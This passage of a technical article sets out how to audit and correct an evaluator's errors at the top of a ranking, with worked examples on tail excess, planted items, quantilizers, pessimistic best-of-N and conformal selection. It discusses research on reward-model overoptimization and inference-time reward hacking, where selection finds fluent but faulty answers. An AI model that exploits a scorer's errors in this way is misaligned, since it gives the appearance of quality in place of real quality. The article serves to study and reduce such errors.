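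Much of the research on this method aims instead to estimate a classifier's accuracy over the whole pool. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) credits Bennett and Carvalho with the idea of dividing items into bands by score to do this with few labels. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reports that sampling from separate groups generally estimates accuracy better than random sampling with the same number of labels. The best allocation for estimating the average over the pool gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it. In the publisher's case, that would put about 220 of the 250 grades in the lowest band and none in the top thousand, so it would be useless for checking the shortlist.

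That allocation also requires knowing, before grading anything, how much the results vary within each group. Yu, Zhai and Sra (*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, 2019) call this assumption unrealistic and propose algorithms that estimate the variation as the labels come in. A publisher could do something similar by grading ten explanations in each band and then using the remaining grades where the curve seems to turn.

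### What a clean result rules out

Suppose all 50 graded explanations from a large band are good. If a share f of the band is bad, the chance of this result is (1 − f)⁵⁰, which falls below 5% when f is above 5.8%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 6%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 grades with no failures.

The bound is tighter for a small band. If the publisher grades 50 of the top hundred and all are good, the same reasoning allows at most four bad ones among the other 50. Grading those too would remove the uncertainty, and is often the best use of money when the shortlist is small.

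These bounds apply to a band as a whole. If the ten highest-ranked explanations in a band of 900 are all bad, a random sample of 50 will miss all ten more than half the time. Errors can also cancel out within a band, for example if biology explanations are overrated and physics ones underrated. Detecting this would require enough grades to divide them by subject.

### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues reduce the top of the calibration curve to a single number, the tail excess. For a chosen quantile τ, it is

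T = 1/(1 − τ) · ∫ from τ to 1 of (Q(u) − μ) du,

where Q(u) is the height of the calibration curve at score quantile u and μ is the average true value of the pool. In words, it is the average value of the items above τ minus the average value of all items. If it is negative, a random pick from the top is worse than a random pick from the whole pool. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

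The top of a ranking can be unsound even when its tail excess is positive. In the publisher's table, the tail excess is about +7 points for the top hundred explanations (30% against 23%), although the next 900 are far better. For the top thousand it is about +52 points, a figure that almost completely hides the bad hundred. The publisher therefore also needs to compare neighbouring bands.

Anyone who looks for faults in many places will find some by chance. Suppose the publisher tests 20 subjects for a negative tail excess, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the evaluator is sound in all of them and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The worst fault will also look larger than it is, for the same reason that the top score in a pool is too high. To correct for this, the publisher can split the grades in two, using one half to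 find possible faults and the other half, which had no influence on where the publisher looked, to confirm or reject them.

Gui and colleagues used this design on their 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. They split the prompts in half and compared the top four answers with all 32. If the top four were worse in one half, they chose the number of candidates that gave the best results in that half and tested whether this limit helped in the other. Then they swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests.

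The limit chosen on one half clearly helped on the other in nine of these tests, eight of them in programming. Gui and colleagues paired each of those nine with each of the other tests. Tail excess was lower in the test where the limit helped in 98.3% of the pairs, and ordinary rank accuracy was lower there in 97.2%. The difference of about one percentage point is well within the uncertainty, so tail excess didn't prove to be a better warning sign than rank accuracy. Its advantage is that it shows which part of the ranking is faulty, and so which pool sizes are at risk.

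A statistic based only on the spread of the highest scores, without any labels, reached 35.5%, which is worse than guessing. One can't tell from the shape of the scores whether the items that received them are good or bad.

Changing τ affected the results slightly. When Gui and colleagues used the top two answers instead of the top four, all six negative results stayed negative and a seventh negative result appeared. With the top eight, one of the six became slightly positive. The source of the answers mattered much more. For Eurus-RM-7B in programming, the tail excess was +13 points for answers written by a Llama model and −13 points for answers written by Claude 3 Haiku. An audit of one pool therefore may not apply to a pool from another source, and an average over several sources can hide a serious fault on one of them.

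Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the share of bad items that score above each level, on a logarithmic scale, for a hint about pools larger than the one tested. If the errors are independent of true value, a curve that keeps getting steeper suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests Laplace-like errors, and a curve that flattens suggests heavy-tailed errors.

The plot requires many graded bad items with high scores. Gui and colleagues didn't attempt it with 32 answers per prompt.

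### Planting known items

Grading a random sample usually misses kinds of item that are rare in the pool. If the publisher is worried about particular kinds, it can add examples of them to the pool and see where the evaluator ranks them. This needs no new grades, because the publisher already knows the value of the examples it added.

Godey and colleagues planted 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 web pages and ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects; 10 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; and 10 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each was a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. The DCLM classifier ranked all the MMLU and GSM8K questions in its top 5%. Classifiers known for more efficient training generally ranked the questions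 higher.

If the evaluator ranked planted items like random pages, the chance that all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions would land in the top 5% would be practically zero. A few dozen planted items can therefore be enough to show a strong preference. Whether the preference is a fault depends on the purpose, since a developer who wants text that resembles exam questions may welcome it.

Godey and colleagues ran the test because they had found exact copies of about 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, compared with 1% for the original OLMo. OLMo 2's developers had used the DCLM classifier, and the original's developers a different one. The planted questions make it plausible that the DCLM classifier contributed to the increase, though the two collections may differ in other ways, and some of the matches were generic questions that could appear on any website.

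The publisher could add to the pool twenty explanations that worked well in classrooms and twenty fluent ones with serious mistakes, all on subjects missing from the labelled sample. If both groups rank equally high, the score doesn't reflect accuracy in those subjects. The added texts should have the same format and length as the rest of the pool, or those differences may affect their scores.

This method tests only for faults that someone has thought of.

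### Comparing the shortlist with the labelled sample

Counting how many items of each kind reach the top can reveal faults nobody expected. The publisher can record simple features of every explanation, such as subject, length, age and source, and compare them across the labelled sample, the pool and the shortlist.

Suppose glaciology makes up 0.1% of the pool and two of the 2,000 graded explanations, but 12 of the top hundred. That makes it 120 times as common on the shortlist as in the pool. Perhaps glaciologists write very well, but the evaluator learned about the subject from only two examples, so it is at least as likely that their scores are too high. Grading those 12 explanations would show which is true. In the earlier example with unfamiliar items, counting how many were in the top hundred would have shown at once that they dominated the top of the ranking.

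Kinds of item missing from the shortlist deserve the same attention. If biology makes up half the pool but none of the top hundred, the evaluator may be giving unfamiliar explanations an average score.

A list of features is never complete, so the publisher can also train a classifier to tell shortlisted explanations from those in the labelled sample and see which features it uses. Some difference is normal, since the shortlist is supposed to be better than the sample. It is more worrying if the classifier uses something unrelated to quality, such as the website an explanation came from.

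The comparison can also show how bad items reach the top. For the six reward models that failed in programming, Gui and colleagues compared the highest-scoring incorrect programs with other incorrect ones. The high-scoring failures looked more polished. They were typically about 13% longer, more often free of syntax errors, and more likely to contain the requested function and a description of what it did. They were also about 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or tests. A reviewer who glanced at these programs might also rate them too highly.

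In the maths experiment where a Tulu reward model scored answers without the questions, by contrast, the top 1% of answers were shorter than the others, had fewer equations and more often lacked a clearly marked final answer. A preference for length therefore can't explain that failure. In both cases, the comparison shows which features are associated with high scores but not which ones cause them.

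### Retraining on resampled grades

The publisher can estimate part of an evaluator's margin of error by training it several times:

1. Draw 2,000 grades at random from the original 2,000, putting each one back before the next draw. Some grades will appear several times and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Train a new evaluator on this resampled set and score the pool.
3. Repeat the process ten or twenty times.
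4. For each explanation, record how much its score varies and how often it reaches the top hundred.

An explanation that makes every shortlist doesn't depend on a few particular grades for its place, but one that makes only three out of ten may be there by luck. The sample has two glaciology grades, and about one in seven resampled sets will contain neither, so glaciology scores will probably vary much more than physics scores.

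Comparing the evaluators does not reveal errors they all share. In the length example, the line fitted to shorter explanations gave the longest one a score of 2.5 when it was worth 0. If the publisher retrained on resampled sets of 2,000 such grades, the scores for that explanation would typically vary by only about 0.01. All the lines would keep rising in the same way beyond the lengths in the sample, so their close agreement would make the wrong score look reliable.

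Evaluators can also share errors that don't come from the grades. Christian and colleagues tested this in their follow-up by training pairs of reward models, one from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model, on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in how the two ranked agency and communion words narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In another series, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

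Even that many comparisons weren't always enough. Reward models trained from Qwen, a third family of language models, still differed clearly from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000. The developers of that pair used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too.

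If the publisher builds all its retrained evaluators from one language model, they will share that model's existing preferences. Building some from other language models would expose more disagreement, but it wouldn't expose a fault in the grades themselves, such as the teachers' consistent bias toward confident writing.

Disagreement also doesn't show which evaluator is right, or whether any of them is. It is most useful for choosing what to grade next.

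### Editing one feature and scoring again

The publisher takes a few hundred explanations, makes the same kind of change to each, and compares the scores before and after. If the edit changes only length, this separates the effect of length from the effect of everything else that long explanations have in common, which comparing groups can't do.

Some edits should leave the evaluator's score almost unchanged, such as replacing an author's name or repeating the last paragraph in other words. Others should lower it, such as reversing a cause and its effect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia, which should have changed the scores little. Gui and colleagues describe earlier work in which fluent but deliberately corrupted steps in worked solutions could keep high scores.

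Near the top of the ranking, a small change in score can decide whether an explanation makes the shortlist. Suppose the scores of the million explanations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.118, as in the worked example with 10,000 items. The hundredth explanation then scores about 4.16 and the two-hundredth about 3.96, so an edit that adds 0.2 to the score would lift the two-hundredth onto the shortlist. The publisher should therefore measure changes in rank as well as in score, and should include high-scoring explanations in the test because an edit may affect them differently from typical ones.

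Edits often change more than intended. When Gui and colleagues removed the questions in the Tulu experiment, they also moved each answer from the chatbot's turn to the user's, and the tail excess for the top 1% fell from about +5 points to −3. With the questions masked and the normal format kept, the excess stayed at about +5 points.

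## What reduces errors at the top, and what does it cost?

Once an audit shows that the top of the ranking is unreliable, the publisher can select less strictly, mark down unfamiliar explanations, improve the evaluator, or limit the share of bad items on the shortlist. Each remedy has a drawback, usually the need for extra grades or the loss of some very good explanations.

### Capping the number of candidates

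If the winner's true value rises and then falls as N grows, the simplest remedy is to keep N near the peak. In the earlier example with a fault in the top 0.1%, the peak was at N = 31. The publisher could draw 3,100 explanations at random, split them into 100 groups of 31 and keep the highest-scoring one from each group. The 100 kept explanations would have an average true value of 0.94, whereas the top hundred of the whole million would be worthless.

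In their split-half test, Gui and colleagues limited the number of candidates only where the top answers were worse than average, and otherwise kept all 32. This rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across 65 combinations of task and reward model (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). The average gain was 9.2 points in the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average. But more than four-fifths of that gain came from four combinations in which it was best to take a single random answer and not use the reward model at all.

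Choosing each cap required about 8,000 answers already known to be right or wrong. A program could check those answers, but the publisher would have to pay teachers to do the checking. Testing a cap on one pool also doesn't show whether it would work on a larger one.

The publisher's audit by score band, which used only 250 grades, suggests a response that takes less work. Picking 100 items at random from places 101 to 1,000, instead of taking the top 100, would raise the expected share of good items from about 30% to about 80%. This works only if the errors are confined to a band that the audit can identify.

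### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N picks from all the candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is a candidate's score. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N, which always takes the highest score. With λ = 2, a candidate that scores 1 is picked over one that scores 0 about 88% of the time.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This comes very close to the highest average proxy score possible at a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. True value still falls if the average number of candidates is too large, so the method doesn't prevent harm by itself.

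The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, sets λ, N or the Poisson average from a sample of items with known true values. It converts their scores to quantiles and looks for the setting at which a small change no longer alters the average true value. For best-of-N, the condition is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

where Q is the calibration curve. With the fault in the top 0.1%, the solution is N ≈ 31.1.

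In the test with deliberately corrupted top scores, a language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. When only the top 5% of scores were wrong, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. The researchers also trained small reward models on a larger model's choices. When selection with these reward models eventually reduced true value, a tuned λ reached the peak value and avoided the decline. When the reward model was misleading from the start, the best λ was 0.

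HedgeTune relies on the winner's expected value having at most one peak as N changes. The paper presents this as a theorem for any true value within fixed limits, but it can't be that general. Suppose items between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, items in the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The winner's expected value is 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50, 0.63 at N = 1,000 and nearly 1 at N = 10,000. A search that starts from small N would stop at N = 3.

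Gui and colleagues compared their cap with a soft method that used score quantiles and the same checked answers. The soft method gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 in the six faulty combinations, almost the same as the cap. Knowing where the evaluator failed seems to have mattered more than how each method weakened the selection.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) choosing at random from the top fraction q of items instead of taking the best. This limits harm even if nobody knows where the evaluator's errors are. Each item is at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from the whole dataset, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of such a draw.

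If one explanation in 10,000 describes a dangerous experiment, the pool contains 100 of them, and in the worst case they fill the top 100 places. If the publisher instead draws its shortlist of 100 at random from the top 1%, it will include at most one dangerous explanation on average.

Best-of-N satisfies the same bound with N in place of 1/q, but a quantilizer selects higher-scoring items on average under the same limit on harm. If the limit is 20 times the harm of a random pick, the average score quantile is 0.975 for a quantilizer with q = 5% and 0.952 for best-of-20.

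In the length example, where the calibration curve is 4u(1 − u), sampling from the top half of the ranking gives an average value of 0.67, the same as a random pick but far above the 0.02 from the top 1%. Sampling from the top 75% (q = 75%) is best, with an average of 0.75, because it excludes the worst of the short explanations. Soft selection from many candidates can't improve on a random pick here, because any preference for high scores moves too much weight to the longest explanations.

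Sampling at random from the top 1% sacrifices a lot of true value if the evaluator is sound. With normal true values and errors half as large, as in the worked example with 10,000 items, the 100 highest-scoring items in a million have an average true value of about 3.5, while 100 drawn at random from the top 1% average about 2.4. The bound also doesn't protect against common harms. If 2% of the pool is harmful and q is 1%, every selected item could be harmful without violating the bound.

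### Ensembles and lower confidence bounds

Weaker selection penalises all high-scoring items alike, including familiar ones that the evaluator scores accurately. To target the penalty more precisely, the publisher can train an ensemble of several evaluators, measure how much they disagree about each explanation, and rank by the average score minus some multiple of the disagreement. This adjusted score is a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of how good the explanation is.

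In the earlier example with 10,000 unfamiliar items in a pool of a million, about 1,360 of them scored above 4, compared with 170 familiar ones. Suppose the ensemble correctly measures the standard deviation of the errors (0.5 for familiar items and 3.5 for unfamiliar ones) and the publisher subtracts twice that from every score. A familiar item still needs a raw score of 4 to keep an adjusted score above 3, but an unfamiliar one now needs 10. Only about 30 unfamiliar items pass, alongside the same 170 familiar ones. (Bayesian shrinkage would remove nearly all of the 30, but it needs a prior.)

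The adjustment also removes good unfamiliar items. A familiar item worth 4 has a 50% chance of passing, while an equally good unfamiliar one has a 4% chance.

Ensembles fail when their members share an error, as the retrained evaluators did in the length example. Subtracting two standard deviations would lower the longest explanation's score only from 2.51 to 2.49. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization, though the second paper stresses that they don't eliminate it.

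### Coverage and pessimistic selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a method knows only the evaluator's average error, how good a choice it can guarantee depends on coverage, which is roughly how likely the language model is to produce good answers by itself. The coverage coefficient C compares the model's probability of giving an answer, π(y), with the probability under some better way of answering, π*(y). It is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers drawn from π*. If one in 50 of the model's answers is excellent and the better way is to give only those, C is 50.

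Let ε be the evaluator's root-mean-square error over the model's answers. When C is at least 16, no method can guarantee a result within ε√C/4 of the better way of answering, because the evaluator can have a small average error and still make large errors on rare answers. Even if ε is 0.01, the evaluator could be off by 1 on each of the publisher's best hundred explanations.

The loss from best-of-N is guaranteed to be at most roughly C/N + ε√N, where ε is the evaluator's error, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. As N grows, the first term falls because a good candidate is more likely to appear, and the second rises because the search finds more of the evaluator's mistakes. With the best choice of N, this limit is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the limit for the best possible method is proportional to ε. Reducing ε to an eighth would therefore reduce the limit to a quarter for best-of-N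 and to an eighth for the best method.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that achieves the better rate. It multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (s − λ)/β),

where s is the proxy score and β sets the degree of caution. The method chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to 1, then draws candidates and accepts each with a chance proportional to its multiplier. They call this pessimistic because it limits how common a rare answer can become, and an average error says least about rare answers.

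Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02. Then λ is 0.8, so the method never chooses an answer that scores below 0.8, and the multiplier rises from 0 at a score of 0.8 to 10 at a score of 1. If the top 0.1% of answers are faulty, the method picks a faulty one about 1% of the time, and the expected value is 0.92. Drawing more candidates doesn't change these two figures, but it pushes the expected value of best-of-N toward 0.

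The experiments show a smaller advantage. Huang and colleagues tested the methods on answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini to three sets of questions, using four reward models and N = 8,192 candidates. On school maths problems with the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method was ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers chose the best β for each comparison but didn't tune N, so the results favour their method more than a comparison with a well-tuned cap on N would.

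They suggest that the advantage is small because these answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a good N is already nearly optimal in that case. The best β also depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so in practice someone has to tune β with checked answers.

Pessimism limits how often the method can give excellent answers when they are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is excellent and the method can multiply an answer's probability by at most 10, it will give an excellent answer at most once in 1,000 tries on average, even if the evaluator recognises excellent answers perfectly.

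### Grading the top and retraining

None of these methods improves the evaluator. The publisher could instead have teachers grade some of the top-ranked explanations, then add those grades to the labelled sample, retrain the evaluator and rank the pool again. Each round adds grades at the top of the ranking, where the current evaluator's mistakes would do the most damage. Hall and colleagues' work supports this approach, since their docking models became much better at finding the very best molecules when the training sample was drawn mostly from the best 1%.

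But new grades help only if the evaluator can represent the pattern in them. In the length example, the first hundred new grades all go to the longest explanations, which are worth almost nothing. The slope of the fitted line falls from 2.4 to 0.22 but stays positive, so the longest explanations stay on top. After another hundred grades, the slope becomes −0.15 and the shortest explanations move to the top, though they are worthless too. A decision tree would do much better because it ties all explanations longer than 0.4 for first place, so grading a random hundred of them would reveal where value peaks.

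If the publisher grades only top-ranked items, the new sample will also be biased. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, describe how this happens in drug discovery. Chemists may prefer to test molecules with a certain structure, and once those results enter the labelled data, the data no longer represent the molecules still to be screened.

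The publisher should therefore spend part of each round on explanations drawn at random from the whole pool. If it grades 200 per round and draws 50 of them at random, it has a 92% chance of including at least one example of a kind of explanation that makes up 5% of the pool. For a kind that makes up 0.1%, the chance is only 5%, so it would have to look for such kinds deliberately. The publisher should also record each explanation's chance of selection, which it needs for importance weighting.

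### Rubrics for the high end

Excellent answers from language models may be too rare to collect in large numbers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the most harmful reward errors are failures to tell excellent answers from very good ones. Its remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks each answer against. The criteria come from comparing strong answers and asking what makes one better than another.

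The strong answers can come from a more capable model. A reward model trained on them might learn to reward that model's style, but a rubric gives credit only for the items it lists. The paper reports that this substantially reduced the harm from training against the score.

A rubric can still omit an important criterion, such as factual accuracy, in which case a fluent answer with a serious mistake may get full marks. Concentrating on the high end also may not be the right choice, since Wen and colleagues' most informative test pairs for best-of-N contrasted an average answer with a poor one.

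### Controlling the error rate of the shortlist

Sometimes the publisher can accept more or fewer than a hundred explanations, but wants to know that most of those it selects are good. Conformal prediction, a common approach in drug discovery, gives each item a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. That frequency is an average over all items, so it doesn't apply to a shortlist.

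In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) studied several thousand molecules tested against HIV, only 3% of which were active. When they selected every molecule whose 90% prediction set contained only "active", about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. This happened because a 10% error rate allows 100 mistakes in every 1,000 molecules tested, only 30 of which are active. With 99% prediction sets, over 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive.

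Their alternative, conformal selection, controls the expected share of bad items among those selected. For a limit of 20%, a simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside a random sample of graded items that played no part in training.
2. For each item in the pool, count the bad graded items that score higher. Add 1, then divide by the number of graded items plus 1. The result is the item's p-value.
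3. Find the largest k for which at least k items have a p-value of 0.2k/m or less, where m is the size of the pool. Select those items.

The p-value estimates what share of the pool is both bad and ranked above the item. Multiplying it by m estimates the number of bad items above that point, and the third step requires this number to be no more than 20% of the list. The guarantee holds for any evaluator, however poor, if the graded items and the pool are random draws from the same population. The 20% limit applies to the average over repeated samples, so a particular shortlist can contain a larger share of bad items.

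Selecting a short list from a large pool requires many grades. With 2,000 graded explanations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, so the shortest list the method can return from a pool of a million has about 2,500 items. A list of 100 would require about 50,000 grades. The publisher can reduce the number of grades needed by treating the top thousand as the whole pool. If it grades a random 200 of them, the method can return a list of as few as 20 from the remaining 800.

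Conformal selection keeps the evaluator's order, so it can't correct errors at the top of the ranking, but it can avoid returning a misleading list. With a 20% limit on bad explanations, it would usually select nothing from the publisher's top thousand, because any list that starts with the faulty top hundred includes too many bad explanations.

### When the graded items don't match the pool

The guarantee does not hold under covariate shift. In the length example, suppose an explanation counts as good if it is worth at least 0.5, as those with lengths from about 0.15 to 0.85 are. All the graded explanations are shorter than 0.4, so the only bad ones among them are very short and have low scores. The graded sample therefore contains no evidence against long explanations. With a limit of 5%, the method would select everything longer than about 0.13, and about 19% of the selected explanations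 would be bad, including all those at the top of the ranking.

Jin and Candès restore the guarantee by giving each graded item an importance weight. The weights complicate the relation between the p-values, so the usual proof for the last step no longer applies. Jin and Candès replace that step with a procedure that sets a separate threshold for each item.

Their formula also includes the tested item's own weight in its p-value, which makes unfamiliar kinds of items harder to select. In the earlier example, biology's weight was nine times that of physics, so without random tie-breaking, the smallest possible p-value for a biology explanation is about nine times that for a physics explanation.

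The correction works only if recorded features explain the whole difference between the sample and the pool. Jin and Candès give the example of colleges, which know graduation results only for the students they admitted. If admissions officers also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, the weights can't correct for that. The weights also can't help with explanations longer than 0.4, because the sample contains none.

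### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Labels needed | What it can lose | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on N or soft selection | Checked items from pools as large as those in use | Gains from a stricter choice | A wrong order within the range still used |
| Quantilizer | None for the harm bound, some to choose q well | Much of the benefit of a sound evaluator | Common kinds of bad item |
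| Ensemble | No new ones | Good unfamiliar items | Errors that all members share |
| Pessimistic selection | Some, to choose β | Excellent but rare answers | Errors on common answers |
| Grading the top and retraining | New grades in every round | Little, apart from the cost of grading | Patterns that the model can't express |
| Rubric | Strong examples to compare | Merits that no criterion covers | Mistakes that no criterion covers |
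| Conformal selection | A random set of unused grades | Good items, when the list is short or empty | A wrong order, and bias from unrecorded features |

If the publisher grades 200 explanations drawn at random from its top thousand, it can use those grades both to estimate how good the top thousand are and to choose from the other 800 by conformal selection. It can then add the graded explanations to the training sample, but it will need to grade a fresh random set to check the retrained evaluator.
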